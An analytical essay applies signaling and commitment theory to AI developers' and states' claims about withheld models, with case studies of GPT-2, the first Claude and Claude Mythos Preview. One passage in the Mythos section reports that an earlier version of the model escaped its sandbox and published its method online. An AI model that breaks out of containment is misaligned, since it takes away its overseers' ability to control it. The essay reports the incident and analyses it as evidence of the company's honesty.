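# The credibility of AI developers' and states' signals about pre-emptive action and withheld capabilities

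## What makes a threat or a promise believable

Leading AI developers, and the governments that watch them, often make statements about things outsiders cannot see. A developer announces that it has trained a model too dangerous to release. Another promises to stop training if its safeguards fall behind, or offers to slow down if its rivals do the same. A state warns that it will sabotage a rival's AI project, and promises never to abuse a lead of its own. These statements matter only if somebody believes them, and the speaker often gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true. Economists and political scientists have studied this credibility problem for half a century, mostly in job markets and wars, and their terms apply to AI with few changes.

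A signal is a statement or act meant to change what others believe about the sender's intentions or capabilities. The sender has a hidden characteristic, called its type, that the audience wants to learn, such as whether a state is aggressive or restrained, or whether a laboratory's unreleased model really is dangerous. The outcome is called separating if different types send different signals, so that the audience can tell them apart, and pooling if every type sends the same signal, so that the audience learns nothing.

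### Senders and audiences

AI developers address several audiences at once. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) lists other developers, users, regulators and the public, and treats any visible output that someone can draw a conclusion from as a signal, including a company's silence. Investors are another audience. Suppose a company signals that it is withholding a powerful model. A customer may conclude that the company is careful, an investor that it is ahead, and a rival that it needs to speed up. An official may conclude that the industry can regulate itself, or that it needs outside regulation. The company probably wants only some of these conclusions, but it cannot choose which ones its audiences draw.

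States signal mainly to rival states, through threats and reassurances, but also to their own firms, which depend on government for contracts and permissions. Signals from states and from AI developers are hard to separate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, cites research on Chinese military analysts who treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power. A foreign defence ministry can therefore read a developer's boast to its customers as evidence about the developer's country. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that some signals are unintentional and that companies may assess the costs of a signal differently from governments.

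### Threats, assurances and the reasons to act early

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to harm a rival if it does something works only with a matching assurance that the rival will be left alone if it complies. Suppose a state threatens to wreck a rival's data centres unless the rival stops training. If the rival expects the attack anyway, it gains nothing by stopping and might as well train faster. Deterrence by sabotage, such as the proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), therefore needs both a believable threat and a believable assurance, but steps that strengthen one can weaken the other. For example, malware already in the rival's power grid makes the threat more convincing but the assurance less so.

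Threats and promises are both commitments, or pledges about what the sender will or will not do later. Patell and Guest call a commitment credible when adversaries believe that the sender will uphold it. They note that game theorists apply a stricter condition, that upholding the commitment must be the rational choice when the time comes. Sincerity when making the commitment does not satisfy that condition. To make a promise believable, a sender may have to remove some of its own later options. Patell and Guest quote Schelling's paradox on this point, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

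Many of the threats and assurances in this field concern pre-emptive or preventive attacks. Pre-emptive action responds to a rival's move that seems imminent, while preventive action responds to a feared later shift of power, and the rival may have no present plan to attack. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off, and traces each kind of war to a failure of commitment.

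Fearon illustrates the pre-emptive case with two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can credibly promise not to. The same problem can arise between states. Suppose state A wins a war with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> if it attacks first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if it strikes second, and war costs states A and B *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of whatever they are disputing. A prefers a peaceful division that gives it a share *x* to attacking only if *x* exceeds *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>. B prefers the same division to attacking only if *x* is below *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. No division satisfies both if the advantage of going first, *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub>, exceeds the two costs combined. For example, if A wins 70 per cent of the time by striking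 first and 40 per cent by striking second, and war costs each side a tenth of the stakes, A insists on more than 60 per cent and B will concede only less than 50. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains much history. European leaders in July 1914 held strong views about the value of striking first but still did not reason this way. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

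Preventive war does not require a first-strike advantage. A rising state could offer its declining neighbour concessions, now and later, that would leave both better off than a war. But the neighbour has reason to doubt that the rising state will keep the deal once it is stronger. Fearon thinks this motive for war is more common and more important than a first-strike advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to a race for superintelligence and warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state gets there. On the distinction above, much of that danger would be preventive, because the other states fear the power the leader would hold afterwards.

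Evidence about the present, such as signs that troops are in barracks or that networks are free of intruders, will help calm a state that fears an imminent strike. But if the state fears a later shift of power, it needs a promise made on behalf of a future government that will hold powers nobody has yet held.

### Why plain statements carry so little

Germany's leaders could have asked Britain and Russia in July 1914 whether they would fight if Austria attacked Serbia. Fearon considers why asking would not have helped. Russia volunteered its answer on 21 July, when its foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written to his ambassador in London that there was bound to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was accurate but had little effect, because the Germans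 knew that Russia would have said the same thing if it had meant to give way.

In Fearon's model, state A is about to seize some disputed territory, and how much it dares to take depends on how willing state B is to fight, which only B knows. Suppose B can first announce how willing it is, with no penalty to either state for the announcement itself. If a tough announcement made A take less, B would make one however unwilling it was to fight. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and takes as much as it would have without it, so the risk of war is unchanged. Game theorists call such an announcement cheap talk, meaning a statement that carries the same penalty, usually none, whether it is true or false. The problem arises only when a state has both private information and a motive to misrepresent it.

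States may exaggerate their strength to win concessions, or hide it when disclosure would spoil a plan. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance, provided it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army than Russia did. But it could not use that knowledge to extract a compromise, because Russia would have had no reason to believe an unsupported claim, and showing how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

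AI laboratories face a new form of Japan's difficulty. The most convincing way for a company to prove that its unreleased model can break into well-defended computer systems would be to publish the methods of attack, but that would reveal much of what it was trying to withhold. A company may also have reasons to understate what its models can do if it fears regulation or imitators.

Cheap talk can still be informative. Fearon allows that a speaker who deals with the same audience repeatedly can build a reputation worth protecting. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows that cheap talk can also change beliefs about a state's intentions when the model lets the threatened side do more than back down or stand firm. A state that concludes it faces an enemy can arm, find new allies or strike first. Because hostile statements risk provoking these responses, a state with no serious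 quarrel has reason not to make them.

The exception for repeated dealings could apply to AI developers, who make repeated announcements to the same customers and officials. But developers can build a reputation for honesty only if their audience eventually learns which statements were true, and an unreleased model provides little evidence. Rosenstock assesses signals by their fakeability, meaning how easily someone could send a signal without doing what it stands for. She concludes that statements of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. They acquire meaning only where the companies that make them reliably act accordingly.

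### Four kinds of cost

The standard way to make a threat or promise believable is to make the signal costly. Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if a sender with less resolve or less capability might be unwilling to bear its cost, a condition that popular accounts tend to omit. An expense that honest and dishonest senders would bear equally readily is no more informative than talk.

In a later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished two ways to incur such a cost. A state sinks costs when it immediately spends something it cannot recover, whatever it does next. It ties its hands when it makes backing down later more costly, for instance by making a public pledge that voters or allies will hold against it. Tying hands costs nothing if no challenge comes. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that the two differ both in when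 the cost is incurred and in whether it depends on what the sender does afterwards. These two properties allow four combinations, of which the literature had named only two. Quek called the others installment costs, which the sender incurs later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs immediately but recovers if it keeps its word. The table sets an AI example from the CSET brief beside an example from relations between states.

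| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example between states | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters can punish a leader for breaking | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | The money spent on mobilising troops | A large investment in testbeds and other test facilities |
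| Installment cost | Later | No | The upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, the sender recovers it by keeping its word | Bomb shelters for civilians | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect |

Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four mechanisms, but Quek finds them in well-known crises. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation made the threat of war easier to believe because war would now be less painful for the United States, though its odds in battle were no better. Soviet intelligence later picked up an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and the report reached Khrushchev shortly before he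 wrote to propose a settlement. He received other alarming reports that day, so nobody can say how much this one influenced him. Real signals usually mix mechanisms in this way, and the four categories are most useful for identifying the mechanisms within a signal.

Quek's cases concern threats, where the sender gets its money back by fighting. For an assurance, the sender must instead get its money back by showing restraint. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept a promise of restraint.

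The AI examples fit the grid less neatly than the table suggests. CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender incurs a cost if it backs down. That definition fits tying hands but leaves out sunk and installment costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. The brief also lists licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms among the sunk costs. Firms would bear much of that expense, but the sender of the signal is the government that imposes the rule, and a cost borne by others is little evidence of how serious the sender is.

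Tying hands, the mechanism that a public safety pledge relies on, works only if an audience is willing to punish a broken promise. In a study of a dozen great-power crises that Quek cites, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found little evidence that the fear of such punishment mattered in any of them. However, Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) in which audience costs did help make assurances credible. A company's audience includes shareholders, some of whom may profit when it breaks a pledge to hold back.

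### How audiences respond to costly signals

The theory so far assumes that receivers draw the conclusions senders expect. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) tested that assumption in three controlled experiments. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not yield as the senders expected. Quek's later paper adds that receivers yielded about equally often with and without the sunk cost, although in theory the cost was high enough to separate resolute senders from bluffers. A threat that cost nothing deterred 51 per cent of recipients in an online game and 56 per cent in a laboratory at MIT.

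The cost in those games was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, so Quek varied it in a new study in December 2017. The study recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of four experiments, one for each mechanism. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They judged how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average scores were as follows:

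| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and firmly tied hands made a threat more believable than a costless one. The rise for high installment costs, from 4.00 to 4.35, could be due to chance. Low costs did not raise credibility for any of these three mechanisms, and the scores fell slightly, though chance could explain the drop. Quek connects this result to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs raised credibility with each increase in cost.

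The column of free threats is a reason for some caution about that last result. A threat that costs nothing is logically the same in all four experiments, yet its score ranges from 3.11 to 4.45, apparently because each questionnaire described the zero cost differently. That gap of 1.34 points is larger than the gain from a high cost under any mechanism except reducible costs. At high cost, reducible costs (4.95) and tied hands (4.91) score almost the same, so much of the larger gain for reducible costs comes from their low starting score. The participants were also bystanders with nothing at stake, and they judged threats, not assurances. Their being amateurs may matter less, since Quek points to a study by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer (2018) in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the general public did.

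*Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley 2024) reports an experiment in which some promises took more effort to send than others but had the same content. Recipients trusted the laborious promises more often, although the senders were not significantly more trustworthy and recipients did not expect them to be when asked directly. Effort that carried no information therefore changed recipients' behaviour, whereas receivers in Quek's early games did not change theirs in response to a cost that should have informed them. Together, these results suggest that an audience's reaction to a signal is weak evidence of whether the signal was honest.

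### A laboratory that withholds its model

In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document on a model's capabilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company had concluded that the model's cyber capabilities made a broad release irresponsible. A hypothetical laboratory with invented numbers can show how much an outsider may infer from such an announcement alone.

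The laboratory knows whether its new model is ordinary or dangerous, but the public does not. If the laboratory withholds the model and the public believes it is dangerous, the laboratory gains prestige worth 8. The delay costs 5 in lost revenue if the model is ordinary and 20 if it is dangerous, because a model that can do more harm can probably also do more paid work. The harm from releasing a dangerous model would lower the laboratory's payoff by 30. All figures are relative to releasing an ordinary model as usual.

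| | Ordinary model | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | −30 |
| Withhold, and the public believes it | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 − 20 = −12 |
| Net gain from withholding | 3 | 18 |

Both types gain by withholding, so both withhold and give the same reason. In this pooling outcome, the audience learns nothing about the model from the announcement.

That calculation assumes the laboratory receives the full 8, but a wary public might give it less. Suppose the public's admiration is proportional to its estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous. An ordinary laboratory then recovers its 5 only if that estimate is at least five-eighths, or 62.5 per cent. If one model in four is dangerous, bluffing falls until only one ordinary laboratory in five does it. Among every hundred laboratories, 25 then withhold dangerous models and 15 withhold ordinary ones. The announcement raises the public's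 estimate from 25 per cent to 62.5 per cent. It cannot raise the estimate further, because a higher one would lead more ordinary laboratories to bluff. Scepticism reduces bluffing, but the claim still has a 37.5 per cent chance of being false.

An outside test can deter bluffing. If it exposes a bluff with probability *q*, a bluffer who is caught loses the prestige of 8 and suffers a penalty of 12 in fines, lost contracts or embarrassment. Its expected gain becomes 8(1 − *q*) − 12*q* − 5 = 3 − 20*q*, which is negative once *q* exceeds 0.15, so even a test that misses most bluffs can be enough. The laboratory with an ordinary model then releases it, the one with a dangerous model still withholds it, and the public has good reason to believe the announcement. The test can also make mistakes about honest laboratories. If it wrongly declares a dangerous model ordinary with probability *f*, the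 honest laboratory's gain from withholding falls to 18 − 20*f*, which stays positive as long as *f* is below 0.9.

To deter a bluff, the test's probability of catching it must exceed (*B* − *D*)/(*B* + *P*), where *B* is the prize, *D* is the bluffer's loss from delay and *P* is the penalty if caught. Without a penalty beyond the lost prestige, this threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.375. If the penalty stays in place but the prize grows from 8 to 20, perhaps because the company is about to list its shares, the threshold rises to 0.47, and a test that is normally adequate may be too weak.

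Delay costs the honest laboratory 20 and the bluffer only 5, so an observer cannot conclude that a laboratory is honest from the revenue it appears to forgo. A non-refundable fee could separate the two. If every laboratory that withheld a model had to pay 4, the bluffer would lose 1 by withholding and the honest laboratory would still gain 14. The fee works because the honest laboratory has more to gain from the signal. Where the dishonest type has more to gain, it will pay any fee that the honest type would pay. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state on its way to a decisive lead would be in this position.

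Even for laboratories, that advantage depends on who bears the harm. The figure of 30 applies only if a laboratory that releases a dangerous model bears all the damage. If others bear most of it and the laboratory bears only 10, withholding the dangerous model yields 8 − 20 + 10, a loss of 2, so the laboratory releases it. The ordinary laboratory, whose model is harmless, still gains 3 by withholding, so laboratories announce only harmless models as too dangerous to release. An outside test with *q* above 0.15 would stop that bluff, but the dangerous model would still be released. To prevent that, the law would have to bar its release or make the laboratory pay for more of the harm.

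## Models announced as too dangerous to release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced that it would not release the full version of GPT-2 because it could be dangerous, much as in the hypothetical announcement above. GPT-2 is a language model that predicts the next word of a text and can continue a short prompt for a page or more. In April 2026 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, gave a similar reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also held back its first Claude model in 2022, but did so quietly.

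### GPT-2 and the staged release

The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and OpenAI trained it on the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the trained model, the training code and the dataset, and published a technical paper and a much smaller version. The post does not contain the words "too dangerous to release", which became the theme of the press coverage. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem.

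*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, describes how the company then published larger versions over nine months, a procedure it called staged release. Each release gave outsiders new evidence.

| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What an outsider could newly learn |
|---|---|---|
| February | A version with 124 million parameters, a technical paper and selected samples | How well the smallest version wrote |
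| May | A version with 355 million parameters, and a large set of outputs from all four sizes | How well the full model wrote |
| August | A version with 774 million parameters | That more than five other groups had reproduced GPT-2 |
| November | The full version, with 1.5 billion parameters | How the full model behaved in anyone's hands |

The samples in the February post proved little because OpenAI had picked them by hand. OpenAI disclosed this and said that even on familiar topics the model wrote something reasonable only about half the time. In May it published about 250,000 outputs for each model and setting, so readers could judge the full model's writing without access to the model.

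Whether GPT-2 was dangerous remained unresolved. The answer depended on what propagandists and spammers would do with fluent text that was easy to produce, and no collection of the model's outputs could show that. Delip Rao, an expert in text generation, told The Verge that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving the model dangerous. He argued that people who make fake news mostly copy and paste pieces of other stories, and that spam filters check a sender's address and recent activity as well as the prose.

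Some researchers dismissed the announcement as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. The circumstances gave them some reason for suspicion. OpenAI had briefed reporters under embargo, so their stories appeared together, and headlines described a machine so powerful that its makers had to lock it up. The February post ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS". She pointed out that a government running a propaganda campaign could afford to rebuild GPT-2 but most academics could not, so withholding the model would shut out the people most likely to find defences.

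Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI, replied that the company had consulted outside experts and had been warning about a class of future systems as well as GPT-2. He conceded that it should have distinguished the two more clearly. He also argued that a full release was irreversible. That is a good reason to wait even if the danger is improbable, so a decision to wait is weak evidence of how dangerous the developer believes the model to be.

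By August, Anandkumar's point about replication looked right. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and her own employer, Nvidia, had trained a version more than five times as large. The restraint of people with no obligation to OpenAI kept a full-sized GPT-2 off the internet. The company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington both withheld their own large models. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. The others' restraint is some evidence that specialists took the worry seriously, though they too could expect credit for looking responsible.

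OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its timetable to give the field a complete test case of staged release, so in its last months the delay was more a demonstration than a precaution.

### What OpenAI reported about misuse

OpenAI had given the full model to four research partners, and they confirmed part of the February warning. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the better outputs. A centre that studies terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and got it to produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI built a program that detected about 95 per cent of the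 full model's text, but the company thought a detector in real use would need an accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent.

Other results favoured release. Readers in a later Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone was writing the code for it. The people discussing misuse knew little about machine learning, and OpenAI thought that press coverage of its announcement had prompted their interest.

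In November OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also said that it could not observe skilled criminals or states, and that several governments had experimented with language models. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or skilled users may have misused it undetected. The delay deserves little credit, because OpenAI still considered its detector inadequate when it released the full model. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, thought at the time that staged release had achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. An outsider looking back could conclude that OpenAI had judged the model's writing ability correctly but that its predictions of misuse remained unproven.

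### The first Claude, held back without an announcement

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company decided to use the model for safety research before offering it to the public, and began deploying it in early 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two dates.

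Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used this delay as one of two company examples in their CSET brief on costly signals. In the central passage, quoted by the forum user ConstableJelly (2023), they argue that Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up revenue, which showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off elsewhere. Their other example was the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, which they treated as a less successful signal.

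They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. The label fits poorly, because Quek defines an installment cost as one the sender bears whatever it does, and Anthropic could have stopped its losses at any time by releasing Claude. The delay still meets the condition for a costly signal, because a company that cared only about revenue would have been less willing to wait.

The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" and had probably ceded the lead in consumer AI, NDTV reported. He said Anthropic had feared starting an arms race, and that the world had probably gained a few months. This is an interested party's account, given years later. A cost is also evidence of a sender's intentions only if the sender expected it. In mid-2022 nobody knew how much money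 a chatbot would make, so Anthropic may have expected to lose much less than it did.

The delay is better evidence than GPT-2 in one respect, because a company that withholds a model quietly gains no publicity, which was the motive critics had attributed to OpenAI. But because Anthropic did not announce the delay, customers and rivals could learn nothing from it while it lasted. Anthropic told them about it in March 2023, when it had begun to sell Claude and could benefit from a reputation for caution.

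Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was on OpenAI's board when it came out in October 2023, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to it. Futurism, relaying the *New York Times*, reported an email in which he reprimanded her and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he also thought the paper too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic. ConstableJelly defended Toner, saying that she had written as a CSET director and that the brief was meant to help policymakers read companies' intentions and did not tell companies how to behave. The quarrel became one of the disputes behind the board's short-lived dismissal of Altman that November. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a claim that he had misrepresented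 directors' views to one another in order to remove Toner. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. His objection about harm and balance does not show that the delay involved little sacrifice, but it does suggest that OpenAI valued looking at least as careful as its rival. A company with that motive might also send the signal insincerely.

### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos, and who gained

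After GPT-2, developers tested their models, added safeguards and then shipped them, rather than adopting gradual release. Anthropic departed from this practice on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker crash or take over a system). It said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

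Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave eleven partners access so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Three partners, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, run large cloud services, and two, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, are security firms. The others were Apple, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. According to Mint, this was five times the price of Opus,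 Anthropic's previous best model.

The same article points out that Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and stood to benefit if people thought it was far ahead. The company had announced the day before that its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Mint still leaned towards believing the warning, partly because leading software companies had joined the project, including Anthropic's AI competitor Google.

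The partners had interests of their own, though. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against cyberattacks, and alarmed customers will probably buy more of it. $2.5 million of the donations went through the Linux Foundation. The partners' participation is still some evidence, since a security company that endorsed an imaginary threat would look foolish when its engineers found nothing. But joining required little of the partners and gave them early use of a tool that might protect their products. A company that gave the claim only a 50% chance of being true would still have had good reason to join.

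A draft of Anthropic's announcement leaked before the launch through a badly configured publishing system. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft warned of coming models that would far outpace defenders. A leak can be valuable evidence if it exposes what a company says in private, but Anthropic had written this draft for the public, so it adds almost nothing to the announcement.

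### What outsiders could check

Security researchers can prove a claim like this in a way that OpenAI could not in 2019, because a program's maintainers can check whether a reported flaw exists. Anthropic published details of several flaws that the programs' maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

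Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of many unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and even a small change to the document produces a different string. When Anthropic later releases a description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had that description in April. This partly solves the problem of proving a capability without revealing the means of attack. But the hashes prove nothing until the company releases the descriptions, and even then they cannot show how much a human helped the model find each flaw.

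Other figures depended on trusting Anthropic, which designed and scored the tests itself. The Decoder reports that in one test, on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. In another, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets and Opus 4.6 of one. If these figures are accurate, the improvement from one model to the next was very large.

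The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own tests. In April Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement could be due to chance, but three successes are enough to show that the model could complete a long attack. The institute's tests are the most useful single piece of evidence for an outsider because they measured the capability directly, did not depend on Anthropic's choice of examples, and were run by a body with no model to sell.

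Anthropic also published information that a company concerned only with its image might have left out. Its system card describes how an earlier version of Mythos Preview escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software, and posted details of its method on public websites. Because the admission is embarrassing, it is some evidence of the company's honesty, but it also makes the model sound formidable. The escape happened while Anthropic was using the model internally, so withholding a model from release addresses only part of the danger.

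### The sceptics' case

Sceptics could start with the precedent of GPT-2. Jack Clark made the public case for withholding it as OpenAI's policy director, and Amodei led the research team that built it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* links the two announcements through Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. This connection is equally consistent with a habit of raising false alarms and with a worry the same people have sincerely held for seven years. Either way, an audience that never saw GPT-2's dangers confirmed has reason to give less weight to these speakers' unsupported word, though the repaired flaws and the institute's results do not depend on it.

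A more specific objection is that other models could do the same work. Cisco, one of the Glasswing partners, ran six leading models over 1.8 billion lines of code, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Ottenheimer, in *Cisco's Mythos Post Throws Anthropic Under the Bus*, reads Cisco's account as an admission that the models are interchangeable and that the results came mostly from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and directs its work. If so, Anthropic withheld a capability its competitors were already selling.

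Ottenheimer complains that Cisco disclosed no method, but that weakens his inference as much as it weakens Cisco's report. Without the number and severity of the flaws each model found, nobody can tell whether the six performed equally well or were all just useful. If rivals improved after 7 April, Cisco's comparison also doesn't show how the models compared on that date.

The Decoder cites security specialists who had noticed a change themselves. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said that AI-written reports of flaws had been obviously wrong or poor until they suddenly improved about a month earlier. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, had argued in late March that AI agents would transform how people find and exploit flaws. Neither observation is specifically about Mythos. Both make Anthropic's general warning more believable, but they also support the sceptics. If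 maintainers could see an improvement before the launch, it probably came from models that people outside Anthropic could already use.

The sceptics therefore have a stronger case that the capability was not exclusive than that it did not exist. The April announcement encouraged readers to believe both that Anthropic's model could do serious damage and that no other model could. However, Anthropic also wrote that such capabilities would soon spread. A company that wanted only to impress investors might have left that out, although the warning also gave partners a reason to hurry.

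### How the withholding ended

On 2 June Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos Preview expands to 150 orgs* (2026). Later that month it released two models built on the same foundation. Claude Fable 5 went to all users. Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of the standard restrictions, went to vetted organisations under Project Glasswing, in what ForkLog describes as a collaboration with the US government. Anthropic planned to admit selected biology researchers later. The public thus gained access to a model of this class about two months after the first announcement.

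Anthropic replaced the restriction on the whole model with restrictions on particular requests and users. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains how these work in Fable 5.1, which became public on 1 September, and in Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 refuses requests for help with high-risk work in cybersecurity or the life sciences, or hands them to an Opus model. Mythos 5.1 relaxes these limits for defenders and researchers whom Anthropic has vetted. On 6 October the company divided its programme for security professionals into three tiers of access, with fewer automatic blocks for those who qualify.

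This broadly follows the plan Anthropic published in April to develop safeguards, try them first on a less dangerous Opus model, and then release models of Mythos's class. But the plan did not specify how good the safeguards had to be, so an outsider could not tell in June whether the safeguards had passed a demanding test or the company had simply decided it had waited long enough.

During the dispute over Fable 5's suspension that month, the newsletter Signal/Noise reported that Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had engaged, thought one flaw in the safeguards could not be fixed without ruining the model's value to defenders. The newsletter summed up the flaw with the request "fix this code". A model must find a vulnerability before it can repair it, and an attacker can use the answer as easily as a maintainer can. Screening by subject therefore blocks some honest work and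 lets some attacks through, and vetting users helps only if it is done well.

### Cost, checks and the speed of rivals

OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, so it lost little by withholding GPT-2 beyond the goodwill of some researchers. A laboratory that privately thought the model harmless could easily have done the same. Anthropic appears to have given up much more in 2026, when it kept its best model from customers whose spending had more than tripled in about three months.

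Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* discussed a rival explanation for the limited release, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos widely. The newsletter Quanta Bits, relaying *The Economist*, reported that the company was throttling access at busy times that spring. If Anthropic could not have served many more customers, it gave up little by turning them away. In the bluffing example above, if the bluffer's loss from delay falls from 5 to zero, the chance of exposure needed to deter a bluff rises from 15 to 40 per cent. Because of the shortage, an outsider should rely less on the forgone revenue and more on the tests, though the shortage does not show that Anthropic was bluffing.

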